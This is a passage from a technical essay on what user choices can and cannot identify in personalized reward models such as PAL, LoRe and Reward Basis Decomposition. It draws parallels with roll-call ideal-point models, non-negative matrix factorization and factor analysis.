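PAL-A trains the mapping $f$ as well, so the positions are no longer given. Any isometry (a shift, rotation or reflection) preserves all distances and therefore all scores. A developer who trains the model twice could get two spaces with different coordinates but the same predictions. In the linear case, where $M = A'A$, rotating $A$ doesn't change $M$. One advantage of a learned mapping is that it can bend the scale to remove an asymmetry that all users share, like the preference for 400 words over 200, but it can't remove asymmetries that differ from user to user.

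If users and responses vary enough, the data determine the learned positions up to an isometry. Otherwise, the data leave more undetermined. Suppose $f$ doesn't bend the space and there are two prototypes, so that all ideal points lie on a line. A response one unit above the line is as far from every user as its mirror image below the line. Users would make the same choices if both responses were at the upper position, so the data don't determine whether the responses are two units apart or in the same place. Adding users doesn't help if they are all mixtures of the same two prototypes. A network may still arrange the responses in a particular way, but that would reflect its design and starting values.

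The data also cannot separate the scale of the space from the noise in users' choices. Doubling every coordinate quadruples all squared distances, but making the choice curve one-quarter as steep leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Developers usually fix the steepness, which gives distances a unit but also assumes that all users are equally consistent. If they aren't, their estimated positions may be wrong. For example, a user at 0.9 has a utility difference of 0.8 between responses at 0 and 1. If carelessness halves that difference, the user chooses between them just like a normally consistent user at 0.7. Comparing responses at 0.5 and 1 could distinguish the two users, since the careless user still slightly prefers 1 while the user at 0.7 slightly prefers 0.5. But a model without a consistency parameter can only adjust the ideal point, so it might place careless users too close to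 the middle.

The data do not determine the overall level of a user's scores for any given prompt. Kang (2026) uses this fact in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*: adding a constant to all of a user's scores for one prompt changes neither the user's choice probabilities nor which response is best. Users compare answers to the same question, so their choices alone do not show whether they are happier with a chatbot's recipes than with its legal advice.

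### Fewer comparisons than features

The discussion so far has not depended on the amount of data. In practice, most users make only a handful of comparisons, and Wang and colleagues proved that for learning a metric, even having millions of such users may not help at all.

Their Theorem 3 gives conditions under which every possible metric fits all the users' answers perfectly, even with infinitely many users. The embeddings are fixed and have $d$ coordinates, and all users share a metric $M$ but each has a separate ideal point. Each user makes at most $d$ comparisons and reports exactly how much closer one response is to their ideal point than the other, which is more information than a choice gives. The responses must also be in general position, which here means that the lines joining any $d$ pairs point in independent directions unless some of the lines form a closed loop. Almost all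 finite sets of points meet this condition.

One feature is enough to see why. The metric is then a single number $m$. A user with ideal point $a$ compares the responses at 1 and 0 and reports the difference in squared distance, which is

$$m(1-a)^2 - ma^2 = m(1 - 2a)$$

If the report is −0.6, then $m = 1$ with $a = 0.8$ fits, and so does $m = 2$ with $a = 0.65$. One comparison from each user can't determine $m$, however many users there are, because each new user adds another unknown ideal point along with the new report. A second comparison by the same user adds a report without adding an unknown. For responses at 3 and 0, that report is $m(9 - 6a)$, and subtracting three times the first report leaves $6m$. If the second report is 4.2, then $6m = 4.2 + 1.8 = 6$, so $m = 1$.

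With $d$ features, each user's $v$ has $d$ unknown numbers. One can replace $M$ with another metric and still reproduce the user's answers by adjusting $v$, because up to $d$ independent equations in $d$ unknowns always have a solution. A user's first $d$ answers may therefore all be needed to locate that user, and only the next one can provide information about the metric.

Language models often use embeddings with thousands of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a user would have to make 4,097 comparisons before the answers were guaranteed to contain any information about $M$, which has about 8.4 million free entries. In the data that Ryan and colleagues used to test PAL, the median user had made 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The data determine even less under Kalandrakis's weaker assumption. When there are fewer comparisons than features and the responses are in general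 position, his condition for known options excludes only a set of ideal points with no volume.

The theorem does not apply if the responses have a simpler structure, such as all lying in a subspace of $r$ dimensions. In that case, $r+1$ comparisons from each user can reveal the metric within the subspace. With exact answers, $r(r+1)/2$ users are enough if the responses are varied and the comparisons well chosen. For example, if a chatbot's responses to a type of question differed in only 20 independent ways, 210 users making 21 comparisons each could be enough, whatever the length of the embedding.

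Wang and colleagues extend this to responses that lie in many different subspaces, perhaps one for each category. Their method learns the metric within each subspace and then combines the results. Together, the subspaces must determine every entry of $M$. With 4,096 features and 20-dimensional subspaces, this takes at least 40,000 subspaces, since each determines only 210 numbers. In simulations with 10 features and 80 one-dimensional subspaces, two noisy choices per user were enough to recover the metric fairly well. The researchers also moved items off their subspaces, and they warn that the method can break down when items are too far away. It is not yet known whether real embeddings fit this structure closely enough. A developer who only needs predictions within one category can do without the full metric.

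PAL avoids the theorem in another way. In its linear version, each user's $v$ must be a mixture of $K$ vectors that all users share, so $v$ can no longer be adjusted freely for each user when the metric changes. A user who makes more than about $K$ comparisons can then help determine the shared parts of the model. By a rough count, with 4,096 features, five prototypes and 22 comparisons per user, the number of answers exceeds the number of unknowns once there are about half a million users. Without prototypes, no number of users would be enough. Counting equations does not prove that the solution is unique, and real choices are noisier than exact reports. Limiting the number of dimensions that $f$ can produce further reduces the number of users needed.

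However, these savings depend on assumptions. If people's tastes are not mixtures of five prototypes, the fitted metric will be the one that best compensates for that mistaken assumption.

### How varied the users must be

More users help only if they differ in the right ways. Kang makes this precise for models that score a response by the dot product of a user's vector $\lambda$ and a representation of the response that all users share. PAL-B has a similar form. Kang finds that such a model can efficiently learn to recommend each user's best response only if the users' vectors span the directions of the representation that can change which response is best.

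To see what this means, let $g$ be the error in a candidate representation of some response. A user with vector $\lambda$ then gets a score that is wrong by $\lambda'g$. Kang averages the square of this error over users, prompts and responses:

$$E\left[(\lambda'g)^2\right]$$

If the average is zero, the error can't be detected from users' choices. The condition requires the average to stay clearly above zero for every candidate model that has nearly the right user vectors but recommends the wrong responses. It doesn't cover errors that never change a recommendation.

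When the condition holds, a simple learner that always relies on its current best estimate has bounded regret, meaning that the total reward users lose by not getting their best response stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so reducing the loss from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data instead of 100 times as much. Kang proves that if the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a broad class.

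The theorems assume that there are finitely many users and that, for each user and prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Free-text responses are often nearly tied, so the margin is a strong assumption. Kang defends it by arguing that people can't reliably judge such close pairs anyway.

Suppose the representation has coordinates for detail and formality, and all current users care only about detail. Their choices then contain no information about how the network should represent formality. This doesn't harm them, but if a later user wanted formal answers, the model would have to use a coordinate that nobody's choices had helped to train. Kang's theorems don't cover new users, but PAL's bound for them suggests the same problem, since part of the error falls only as more people take part in training.

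### The mean and spread of a reward

Some reward models, including the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, give each response a distribution of scores instead of a location. They are meant to show which responses people disagree about, but they too leave some numbers undetermined. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version in which the score of response $j$ is normally distributed with mean $r_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. The chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

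$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, this is 76%. It is also 76% if all four numbers double, or if both means rise by 10. Choices therefore can't determine both the means and the spreads. In a Bradley-Terry model the noise has a fixed size, so only the constant is free. (The proof concerns a common shift and a common change of scale. It doesn't show that the ratio between two responses' spreads is undetermined.)

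Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two anchors, which are fixed thresholds of quality. Their method also requires the probability that each response's score exceeds each threshold. These two probabilities are enough to determine the score's mean and standard deviation. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and the score exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

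In experiments on four datasets with divided annotators, models trained with anchors did better than those trained without. But the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scores are in the outside judge's units. A judge that always gives a response the same score provides no direct evidence about how much people disagree about it, so the fitted spread is not simply a measure of disagreement. Asking many people whether a response is good enough would be more informative, but only if they mean roughly the same thing by "good enough".

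### Quantities that are safe to report

The following are safe if the assumed utility and error curve are about right and there are enough comparisons:

- The probability that a user picks one response over another, for pairs similar to those that users have compared.
- How often two users would make the same choice on a stated set of pairs. This does not depend on coordinates at all.
- The difference between two responses' scores for one user and one prompt, in units of that user's noise. Comparing such differences between users requires the further assumption that they are equally consistent.
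- Which side of a roll call's dividing line a legislator is on.
- On a one-dimensional map of legislators, their order and the ratios of the gaps between them, once someone has decided which end is left.
- On a map of legislators with more dimensions, proportions along a straight line, such as one senator being halfway between two others. Distances in different directions can be compared only under a stated convention.
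- With fixed embeddings, the metric and a user's phantom ideal point within the subspace that the responses span, if users made more comparisons than the subspace has dimensions or the model restricts how they can differ.
- In a learned space, ratios of distances, if both the responses and the users' ideal points vary in every direction. Individual coordinates are not safe to report, because a rotation would change them.

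## Prototypes and user weights

A PAL user's weights depend on where the prototypes are, and people's choices don't determine those locations, even if they determine every ideal point exactly. So a weight of 0.8 on a prototype doesn't necessarily mean that the user is 80% one type of person.

### Many sets of prototypes fit equally well

A score in PAL-A depends on the user's ideal point but not on which prototypes and weights produce it. On the line from brief to detailed responses, any two prototypes with 0.2 and 0.9 between them can represent the users at those points. If the prototypes are at $p$ and $q$, a user at $a$ has a weight of $(q-a)/(q-p)$ on the prototype at $p$.

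| Prototypes at | Weight on the first, user at 0.2 | Weight on the first, user at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 80% | 10% |
| −1 and 2 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 and 5 | 96% | 82% |

All four models predict the same choices for these users. With prototypes at 0 and 1, the two users look like opposite types, but with prototypes at 0 and 5, both are mostly the first type. The order of the users stays the same, and someone halfway between them always has a weight halfway between theirs, but this only restates their positions on the line.

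In more dimensions, the ideal points lie in the convex hull of the prototypes, which is a segment for two prototypes and a triangle for three. Any other $K$ points whose hull contains all the users give the same predictions. To see this, write the prototypes as the columns of a matrix $P$, and let $T$ be any invertible matrix whose columns each sum to one. Then

$$Pw = (PT)(T^{-1}w)$$

The columns of $PT$ are the new prototypes, and $T^{-1}w$ contains the user's new weights, which still sum to one. The only condition is that no user's new weights are negative. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (Javadi and Montanari, 2017) describes a simple way to make such a change by pushing one prototype directly away from another. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron, 2022) states that a model with nonnegative weights that sum to one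 and unrestricted prototypes is never identifiable.

If there are more prototypes than the space needs, the weights are ambiguous even when the prototypes are known. With prototypes at 0, 0.5 and 1, a user at 0.5 could be entirely the middle type or an equal mixture of the two outer ones.

PAL-B further restricts its prototypes by giving each a length of one. With two prototypes, this is enough to determine them, because the users' vectors for a prompt lie on a straight line, which crosses the sphere of length-one vectors at only two points. But the length of one is a modeling choice, and there may be no users near those points.

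### Rules that make prototypes unique

The same problem arises in non-negative matrix factorization, which represents data such as images as non-negative mixtures of a few non-negative parts. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, showed that requiring only the weights to be non-negative leaves infinitely many solutions. Requiring non-negative parts as well still doesn't make the solution unique if all the data are positive, because there is then room to move the parts slightly.

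They also found conditions under which the parts are unique, and tested them on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. A standard program recovered all 16 limb positions. The torso, which was the same in every drawing, broke one of the conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the recovered limbs. Something similar could happen in a reward model. If all users want accurate answers, for example, there is no basis in the data for assigning that preference to one prototype rather than another.

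Prototypes in PAL can have negative coordinates, so PAL would need a different rule. One option is to require that each prototype have at least one user who matches it exactly. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this idea to the analysis of hyperspectral images, where each material must have a pixel showing only that material. Chen and Gu (2023), in *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis with Binary Responses*, use it for a psychological model in which each person is a mixture of extreme profiles. They consider the assumption mild and give the example of a 1978 medical study with four profiles. One profile is "asymptomatic", and a large sample of patients very likely includes somebody without symptoms.

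It is less clear that any chatbot user's preferences exactly match a prototype. If the true types were at 0 and 1 but the most extreme users were at 0.2 and 0.9, this rule would put the prototypes at 0.2 and 0.9. PAL can't place a user exactly at a prototype, because the softmax function never produces a weight of exactly zero or one. Its prototypes therefore always lie at least slightly beyond the most extreme users, and how far beyond probably depends on the starting values and on when training stops.

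Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, requires the prototypes to lie within the convex hull of the data. Javadi and Montanari think this is too strict, so their method allows prototypes outside the hull but adds a penalty that grows with their distance from it. They illustrate the problem with 250 simulated mixtures of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and a fat, each containing at least two of the four. A standard factorization program reproduced the infrared spectra of the mixtures almost perfectly but got the spectra of the pure substances wrong. A method that assumed some samples were pure also got them wrong.

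Another rule is to choose the prototypes whose hull has the smallest volume. On a line, this again selects the most extreme users. In a plane, it selects the smallest triangle around all users, which may not be unique. For example, if the users fill a disc, the smallest triangle can be rotated around it without changing its area. The rule recovers the true triangle if the users are spread far enough into its corners, a condition called "sufficiently scattered". Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, developed a method that usually works under a much weaker condition. For a triangle, it requires two users on each side, meaning users who mix only two of the three prototypes. But even when the smallest hull is unique, it can be hard to find. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2024) points out that the problem is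 not convex, so a program may stop at a larger hull.

All these rules depend heavily on the users at the edge. With only a few comparisons per person, some users will seem extreme because of errors in their estimated positions. Vu Thanh and colleagues instead limit where prototypes can be. Their data are film ratings from 1 to 5, and they require all of a prototype's ratings to fall in that range, so that it can be read as an imaginary viewer.

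### New users outside the hull

Models that make the same predictions for all current users can make different predictions for a new one. Suppose a new user has an ideal point at 1.5 and compares responses at 1 and 1.6. A model with prototypes at −1 and 2 can place this user correctly and predict a choice of 1.6. A model with prototypes at 0 and 1 can place the user no higher than 1, so it wrongly predicts a choice of 1, however many comparisons the user makes. The earlier users' choices provide no evidence about which pair of prototypes is better.

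Rules that make the prototypes unique can make this problem worse, because the smallest hull leaves out the most potential users. On a line, the smallest hull runs from the lowest training user to the highest. If ten training users and one new user are drawn at random from the same population, the new user has a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside that range. With 1,000 training users, the chance is only 0.2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for users outside the hull. They suggest that a model could keep learning new prototypes as people arrive, but they leave this for future work. Prototypes spaced further apart would cover more people, but a few inconsistent choices could then move a new user's estimated position further.

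### LoRe

Low-rank reward models mix reward functions instead of ideal points. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that gives each response several scores. A user's score for the response is a weighted average of these. As in PAL, each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. The method learns only these weights for a new user.

Bose and colleagues note that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe, since each of its prototypes gives every response a score. PAL-A also has this form if $f$ is linear, because the weighted average of the squared distances from a response to the prototypes equals the squared distance to the user's ideal point plus a number that is the same for every response and so doesn't affect choices. The weights in LoRe are therefore no more unique than those in PAL. Other reward functions fit equally well if mixtures of them can reproduce every user's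 scores.

Bose and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were mixtures of ten existing reward models, which is the form that LoRe assumes. In the most varied population, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single Bradley-Terry model. They also tested LoRe on real choices from PRISM, training on 643 users and testing on 643 new ones, with fewer than four examples per user on average. For the new users, they reported accuracies of 71.0% for LoRe, 61.0% for the Bradley-Terry model and 59.0% for PAL.

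A fault in the code makes these accuracies unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that LoRe's released code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list. The rejected response therefore reached the language model with extra brackets and quotation marks, and LoRe could pick the winner from the formatting alone. The test data had the same fault, so testing on new pairs did not expose it. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model that supplied the embeddings.

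LoRe's developers said privately that the fault had affected the published accuracies. The published 71.0% is far below 98%, and it is unclear how much of that gap the fault explains. The other methods in that comparison used the same embeddings, so PAL's scores may be wrong too.

### Splitting weights into a shared and an individual part

Even with correct data, it is hard to tell from a user's weights in LoRe which preferences are the user's own and which ones everybody has. Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate the two. In RBD, user $u$ gives a response $x$ the score

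$$r_u(x) = e(x)'V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding and each of the $K$ columns of $V$ is a direction in the embedding space. The weights $\bar w$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's deviation from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives a single reward model for the whole population, so one can measure how much the individual part improves predictions.

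The weights in RBD can be negative. Suppose there is only one direction, from brief to detailed. With positive weights, all users rank the responses in the same order, so the model can't represent one user who likes detail and another who dislikes it. LoRe can represent both only with a second direction pointing the opposite way. On simulated data with opposed users, LoRe's accuracy was 51% with one direction and 89% with two, while RBD reached 89% with one.

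Allowing negative weights also makes individual weights even harder to interpret. As in the roll-call model, we can replace $V$ by $VR$ and all weights $w$ by $R^{-1}w$, for any invertible matrix $R$, without changing any score. For example, suppose a user has a weight of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on formality. If we replace the detail direction by the sum of the two and keep the formality direction, the same user has weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The user now seems to dislike formality, but every predicted choice is the same. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions $V\bar w$ and $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$, which don't depend on $R$.

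Choices alone don't determine the split between the population direction $\bar w$ and the individual parts $\delta_u$ either, because adding a vector to $\bar w$ and subtracting it from every $\delta_u$ leaves each user's direction unchanged. RBD fixes the split by penalizing the size of each part. With the selected penalty strengths, 0.01 for $\bar w$ and 10 for $\delta_u$, the population direction equals 99.9% of the average of the users' directions. It is therefore essentially an average and need not describe a preference that everyone shares.

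### What the individual part added

Eldagla and colleagues applied RBD to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 15,000 people in five countries. They included 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and 1,029 users from PRISM, with far fewer comparisons each. They computed all embeddings with Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, without training it further.

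On Community Alignment, RBD was about 3 percentage points more accurate than Skywork-Reward's own scores, and all of the gain came from the population direction. The individual terms lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points. They still didn't improve accuracy when the researchers removed the penalty on them or looked only at users with at least 200 comparisons. In both datasets, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did.

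Learning about new users didn't help either. The researchers fitted the model to 140 of the Community Alignment users and used it to predict the choices of the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction only | With the user's own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are about one to one and a half times their standard deviations, so they could be due to chance, but none favors the individual terms. The corrected version of LoRe did worse than RBD on Community Alignment. It predicted over 99% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, about 3 points below Skywork-Reward. It had apparently memorized the training pairs instead of learning what people wanted.

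A method that cannot detect individual preferences would also produce a null result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data containing preferences they had planted. In one test, they created 60 artificial users with different likes and dislikes, who all judged the same responses. A direction fitted to each user predicted 91% of new choices, compared with 52% for a single direction shared by everyone. In another, they modified the real PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With about 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, and the method assigned 99% of users to the right group. Recognizing individuals was harder, and in simulations with many distinct users, RBD matched only about half of them to their own planted preferences.

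The population direction was useful for prediction, but its coordinates were less stable than its scores. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, where 1 means identical, yet their scores correlated at 0.92 and their accuracy was almost equal. This is possible because embeddings vary little in some directions, so a large change to the fitted direction there hardly affects any score.

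The researchers also compared the population direction with directions for concepts such as confidence and formatting, which they derived from example texts written by a language model. No cosine was above 0.08. When a second language model wrote examples from the same prompts, the new concept directions had an average cosine of 0.67 with the old ones, and the cosine for repetition was −0.25. The name a researcher gives a fitted direction can therefore depend on which model wrote the examples.

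### How far the null result goes

The planted preferences were strong. The weakest one reported for PRISM was half as long as a typical difference between the embeddings of two responses. These embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so a typical difference extends about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction. The planted preference was therefore about 32 times as large as a typical difference along such a direction. The test shows that RBD would have detected a preference that strong, but RBD could have missed a much weaker one. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

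The choice of encoder may also matter. Skywork-Reward produces one score for everybody, so its embeddings may retain little information about the features on which people differ. RBD's rewards are also linear in those embeddings, and users can differ only along a few shared directions, at most 20 in these experiments. If each person has unusual tastes of their own, such a model will miss most of them.

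Eldagla and colleagues did not test PAL, which can transform the embeddings nonlinearly and, in its larger versions, retrain the encoder. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated Ryan and colleagues' comparison on PRISM with an 8-billion-parameter model. PAL scored 56.7% and one shared Bradley-Terry model scored 63.3%, but this comparison has the same limits as the earlier one.

Some evidence also suggests that PRISM contains individual preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict choices from a sample of the dataset. Without information about the user, it was right 62.4% of the time. This rose to 64.0% when it first inferred a description of the user, and to 66.2% when it also had the user's stated wishes and priorities. The gains are small, but the same model made the predictions each time. Ryan and colleagues generated descriptions of PRISM users from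 their choices alone and had a language model compare them with the users' own statements of what they wanted. With the largest model, the description matched the right user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's about 47% of the time.

The RBD experiments therefore do not show that people in these datasets all want the same thing, but they do give a good reason not to read fitted weights as types of people. In both datasets, knowing a user's weights did not help predict that user's choices, so a developer would have learned nothing useful about the user from a label based on those weights.

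Developers can check whether PAL's user weights describe individuals by giving each user the average weights, or another user's weights, and measuring whether accuracy on new choices falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, they have no evidence that the weights describe individuals. A drop would show that users differ in ways that help predict their choices, but many other sets of prototypes would still predict the same choices. Describing someone as "80% the first type" would also require evidence that the type exists, such as a group of users who consistently choose as the prototype would.

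Even similar users may be poor substitutes for one another. Zhang and colleagues grouped users around 50 prototypes, based on descriptions of their preferences. When their model judged PRISM responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, it was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% when it used the user's own preferences. Part of the gap may be because the similar users had been talking about other subjects.

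## Distance, direction and shared quality

PAL-A and Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) both describe each user by a vector. PAL-A is a distance model, so a response scores highest at the user's ideal point. RBD is a direction model that scores a response by the dot product of its position and the user's vector, so moving the response further in the user's direction always raises the score. The two formulas are closely related, and comparisons among ordinary responses often can't show which one is right.

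### Expanding the squared distance

Write $x$ for a response's position and $a$ for a user's ideal point. Then

$$-\lVert x - a \rVert^2 = 2a'x - \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The term $-\lVert a \rVert^2$ is the same for every response, so it cancels when a user compares two of them. The term $-\lVert x \rVert^2$ depends on the response but not on the user, so only the dot-product term $2a'x$ can lead users to different choices. With a Mahalanobis distance, the matrix $M$ goes between the vectors in each term, and the argument stays the same.

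A distance model in $d$ dimensions is thus a direction model in $d+1$ dimensions. The extra coordinate of each response is its squared length, and every user has a weight of −1 on it. For the three responses on the line from brief to detailed, this gives:

| Response | Position and its square | User at 0.2, weights (0.4, −1) | User at 0.9, weights (1.8, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
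| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.60 | 0.80 |

These are the utilities from the original example plus a constant for each user, 0.04 for the user at 0.2 and 0.81 for the user at 0.9. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) use the same expansion in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* to show that cosine similarity between texts leaves out the squared-length term.

If we let the weight on the extra coordinate vary, the score becomes $v'x - c\lVert x \rVert^2$. A user with a positive $c$ has an ideal point at $v/(2c)$. A user with $c = 0$ has only a direction. A user with a negative $c$ has a worst point and likes responses better the further they are from it. The ordinary distance model sets $c$ to 1 for everyone, and the ordinary direction model sets it to 0.

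In PAL-B, every response has length one, so $-\lVert x \rVert^2$ is always −1 and cancels too. The dot product therefore ranks responses by their distance to the user's vector $z$, which makes PAL-B a distance model on the sphere. The best response is the point on the sphere in the direction of $z$, and the worst is the opposite point. For the earlier user with the vector (0.8, 0.2), the best response would be at about (0.97, 0.24) and would score 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 for a response at (1, 0).

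### Outside the range of the comparisons

Suppose a user wants answers of 200 words but has only compared answers of 50, 100 and 150 words. A distance model and a direction model both rank the 150-word answer first and the 50-word answer last. If a developer then trains a chatbot to maximize either model's score, the distance model rewards 200-word answers most, while the direction model keeps rewarding longer ones.

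The user's choices contain some information about which model is right, because someone near their ideal length should care less about another 50 words. In the table, $x$ is length in hundreds of words, and all the models use a logistic curve. The distance model's score is $-(x-2)^2$, and the two direction models' scores are $2x$ and $1.82 \ln x$.

| Choice | Distance model | Direction model, length | Direction model, log length |
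|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words over 50 | 78% | 73% | 78% |
| 150 words over 100 | 68% | 73% | 68% |
| 150 words over 50 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 400 words over 200 | 2% | 98% | 78% |

A developer would need about 300 comparisons of 50-word with 100-word responses, and another 300 of 100-word with 150-word responses, to have a good chance of distinguishing the distance model from the direction model based on length. Distinguishing the distance model from the direction model based on log length would take well over 100,000 of each. The user's growing indifference could mean that 200 words would be ideal, or only that each additional word matters less than the last. A few comparisons of 200-word with 400-word responses would show which explanation is right. Showing users some responses that are probably too long is therefore much more informative than collecting more comparisons in the usual range.

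Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from the model it started from. The penalty limits how much longer the answers become, but nothing makes them stop at the length the user wants.

A distance model can also misestimate the ideal length. If this user were as careless as the one in the earlier example, the model would estimate it at about 150 words instead of 200. For a user who always wants more words, the model would still estimate an ideal length, even though none exists.

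An ideal point in a learned space does not guarantee that there is a best length in words. For example, a network could place a text of $x$ hundred words at $x/(1+x)$ on a line. If the user's ideal point is at 1, a longer text is always closer to it, but no text reaches it.

### Ends against the middle

Roll-call models start from ideal points, but Clinton and colleagues showed that the squared ideal-point terms cancel when a legislator chooses between two outcomes. The chance of a yea can then only rise or only fall from left to right, so such a model can't represent a bill that both the left and the right oppose because it is too moderate.

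Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, give the example of an early 2019 House vote on a bill to prevent a government shutdown. Republicans opposed the bill because it didn't fund a border wall, and some liberal Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut border detention spending enough. The method of Seo, Lim and colleagues treats such protest votes as exceptions to the usual curve, while Duck-Mayr and Montgomery change the curve.

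They use the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin published in 2000 for survey questions. One of Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's examples is a survey statement that endorses the current level of immigration enforcement. People who disagree may want more enforcement or less. The model therefore imagines four responses: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. It then adds up the probabilities of the two kinds of agreement. If $t$ is a person's position minus the item's, the result for a yes-or-no question is

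$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(t-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2t-\tau)}}{1 + e^{\alpha(t-\tau)} + e^{\alpha(2t-\tau)} + e^{3\alpha t}}$$

The terms in the denominator stand for the four responses in the order above. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how sharply the item separates people, and $\tau$ controls how close a person has to be to the item to agree. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = -1$, a person at the item's position agrees 73% of the time. At distances of 1, 2 and 3 on either side, the rate falls to 57%, 29% and 12%.

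The model can also fit ordinary partisan votes. If the item lies beyond the most extreme person, everybody is on the same side of it and the curve only rises or only falls. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 400 votes by 100 people from the standard model, and the two models' estimated positions correlated at 0.999. The more flexible curve therefore loses little accuracy when the standard model holds, and it adds only one parameter per item.

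For the House of 2019–2020, the standard model placed four progressive Democrats known as the Squad, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, among the moderates. The unfolding model placed them as the most liberal members of the House. It also fit the votes better, with a log-likelihood of −34,595 instead of −37,308. But averaged over roughly 350,000 individual votes, the improvement raised the typical probability the model gave to the vote actually cast by less than one percentage point. An average measure of fit can therefore barely change when a model corrects a large error about a few people. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that nearly 17% of the roll calls had a curve that rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. In the Congresses from 2007 on, the share ranged from about a tenth to a third.

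Similar patterns appear on the Supreme Court. In a 2015 case about Maryland's taxes, the conservative justices Scalia and Thomas and the liberal justices Ginsburg and Kagan all dissented, for different legal reasons. The standard model fitted a nearly flat curve, as if the votes were unrelated to ideology. The gain was much smaller in a survey of 2,621 people about immigration, where the correlation between people's estimated positions and their self-described ideology rose only from 0.618 to 0.627.

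It is less clear why a legislator would vote against the closer of two outcomes. Some members may compare the bill with a third option. Suppose current policy is at 1, the bill is at 0 and a stronger bill that might come later is at −1. A member at −0.8 prefers the bill to current policy, but likes the stronger bill best and may vote nay to hold out for it. Members may also rebel to show voters that they are committed to a cause. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery don't claim to settle the question.

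Another explanation is a second dimension. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated votes with two dimensions and no ends-against-the-middle voting, and their model recovered the first dimension. But they acknowledge that the model would give misleading results if the second dimension were related to extremity, for example if party loyalty is weaker among extreme members. The Squad might fit that description, and it would be difficult to rule this out from roll calls alone.

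If a reward model is trained on thumbs up or thumbs down ratings of single responses, users who find a response too short and users who find it too long both click thumbs down. A direction model would then misread one of the groups. If users instead compared a shorter response with a longer one, the two groups would usually choose differently.

### How one line produces two factors

Factor analysis explains ratings by giving each person a few scores and each item a weight, or loading, on each score. It is a direction model, and it can find two factors even when people differ in only one way. Suppose people at $a$ rate items at $x$ by the squared-distance formula, $2ax - x^2 - a^2$. A person's position $a$ and its square $a^2$ both affect the ratings, and the square isn't a fixed multiple of the position, so factor analysis needs a second factor. The methodologists Wijbrandt van Schuur and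 Henk Kiers warned in 1994 that single-peaked data produce a spurious extra factor of this kind.

A small example has three people and three items at −1, 0 and 1.

| Person | Item at −1 | Item at 0 | Item at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Across people, the ratings of the two outer items have a correlation of −0.85, while the middle item has a correlation of 0.28 with each of them. A single factor can't produce this pattern. With one factor, each correlation is proportional to the product of two loadings, so the product of all three correlations can't be negative, as it is here. If an analyst found two factors, the second would be the square of the first and would add no information about these people, although the analyst might call the first "left versus right" and the second "moderate versus extreme".

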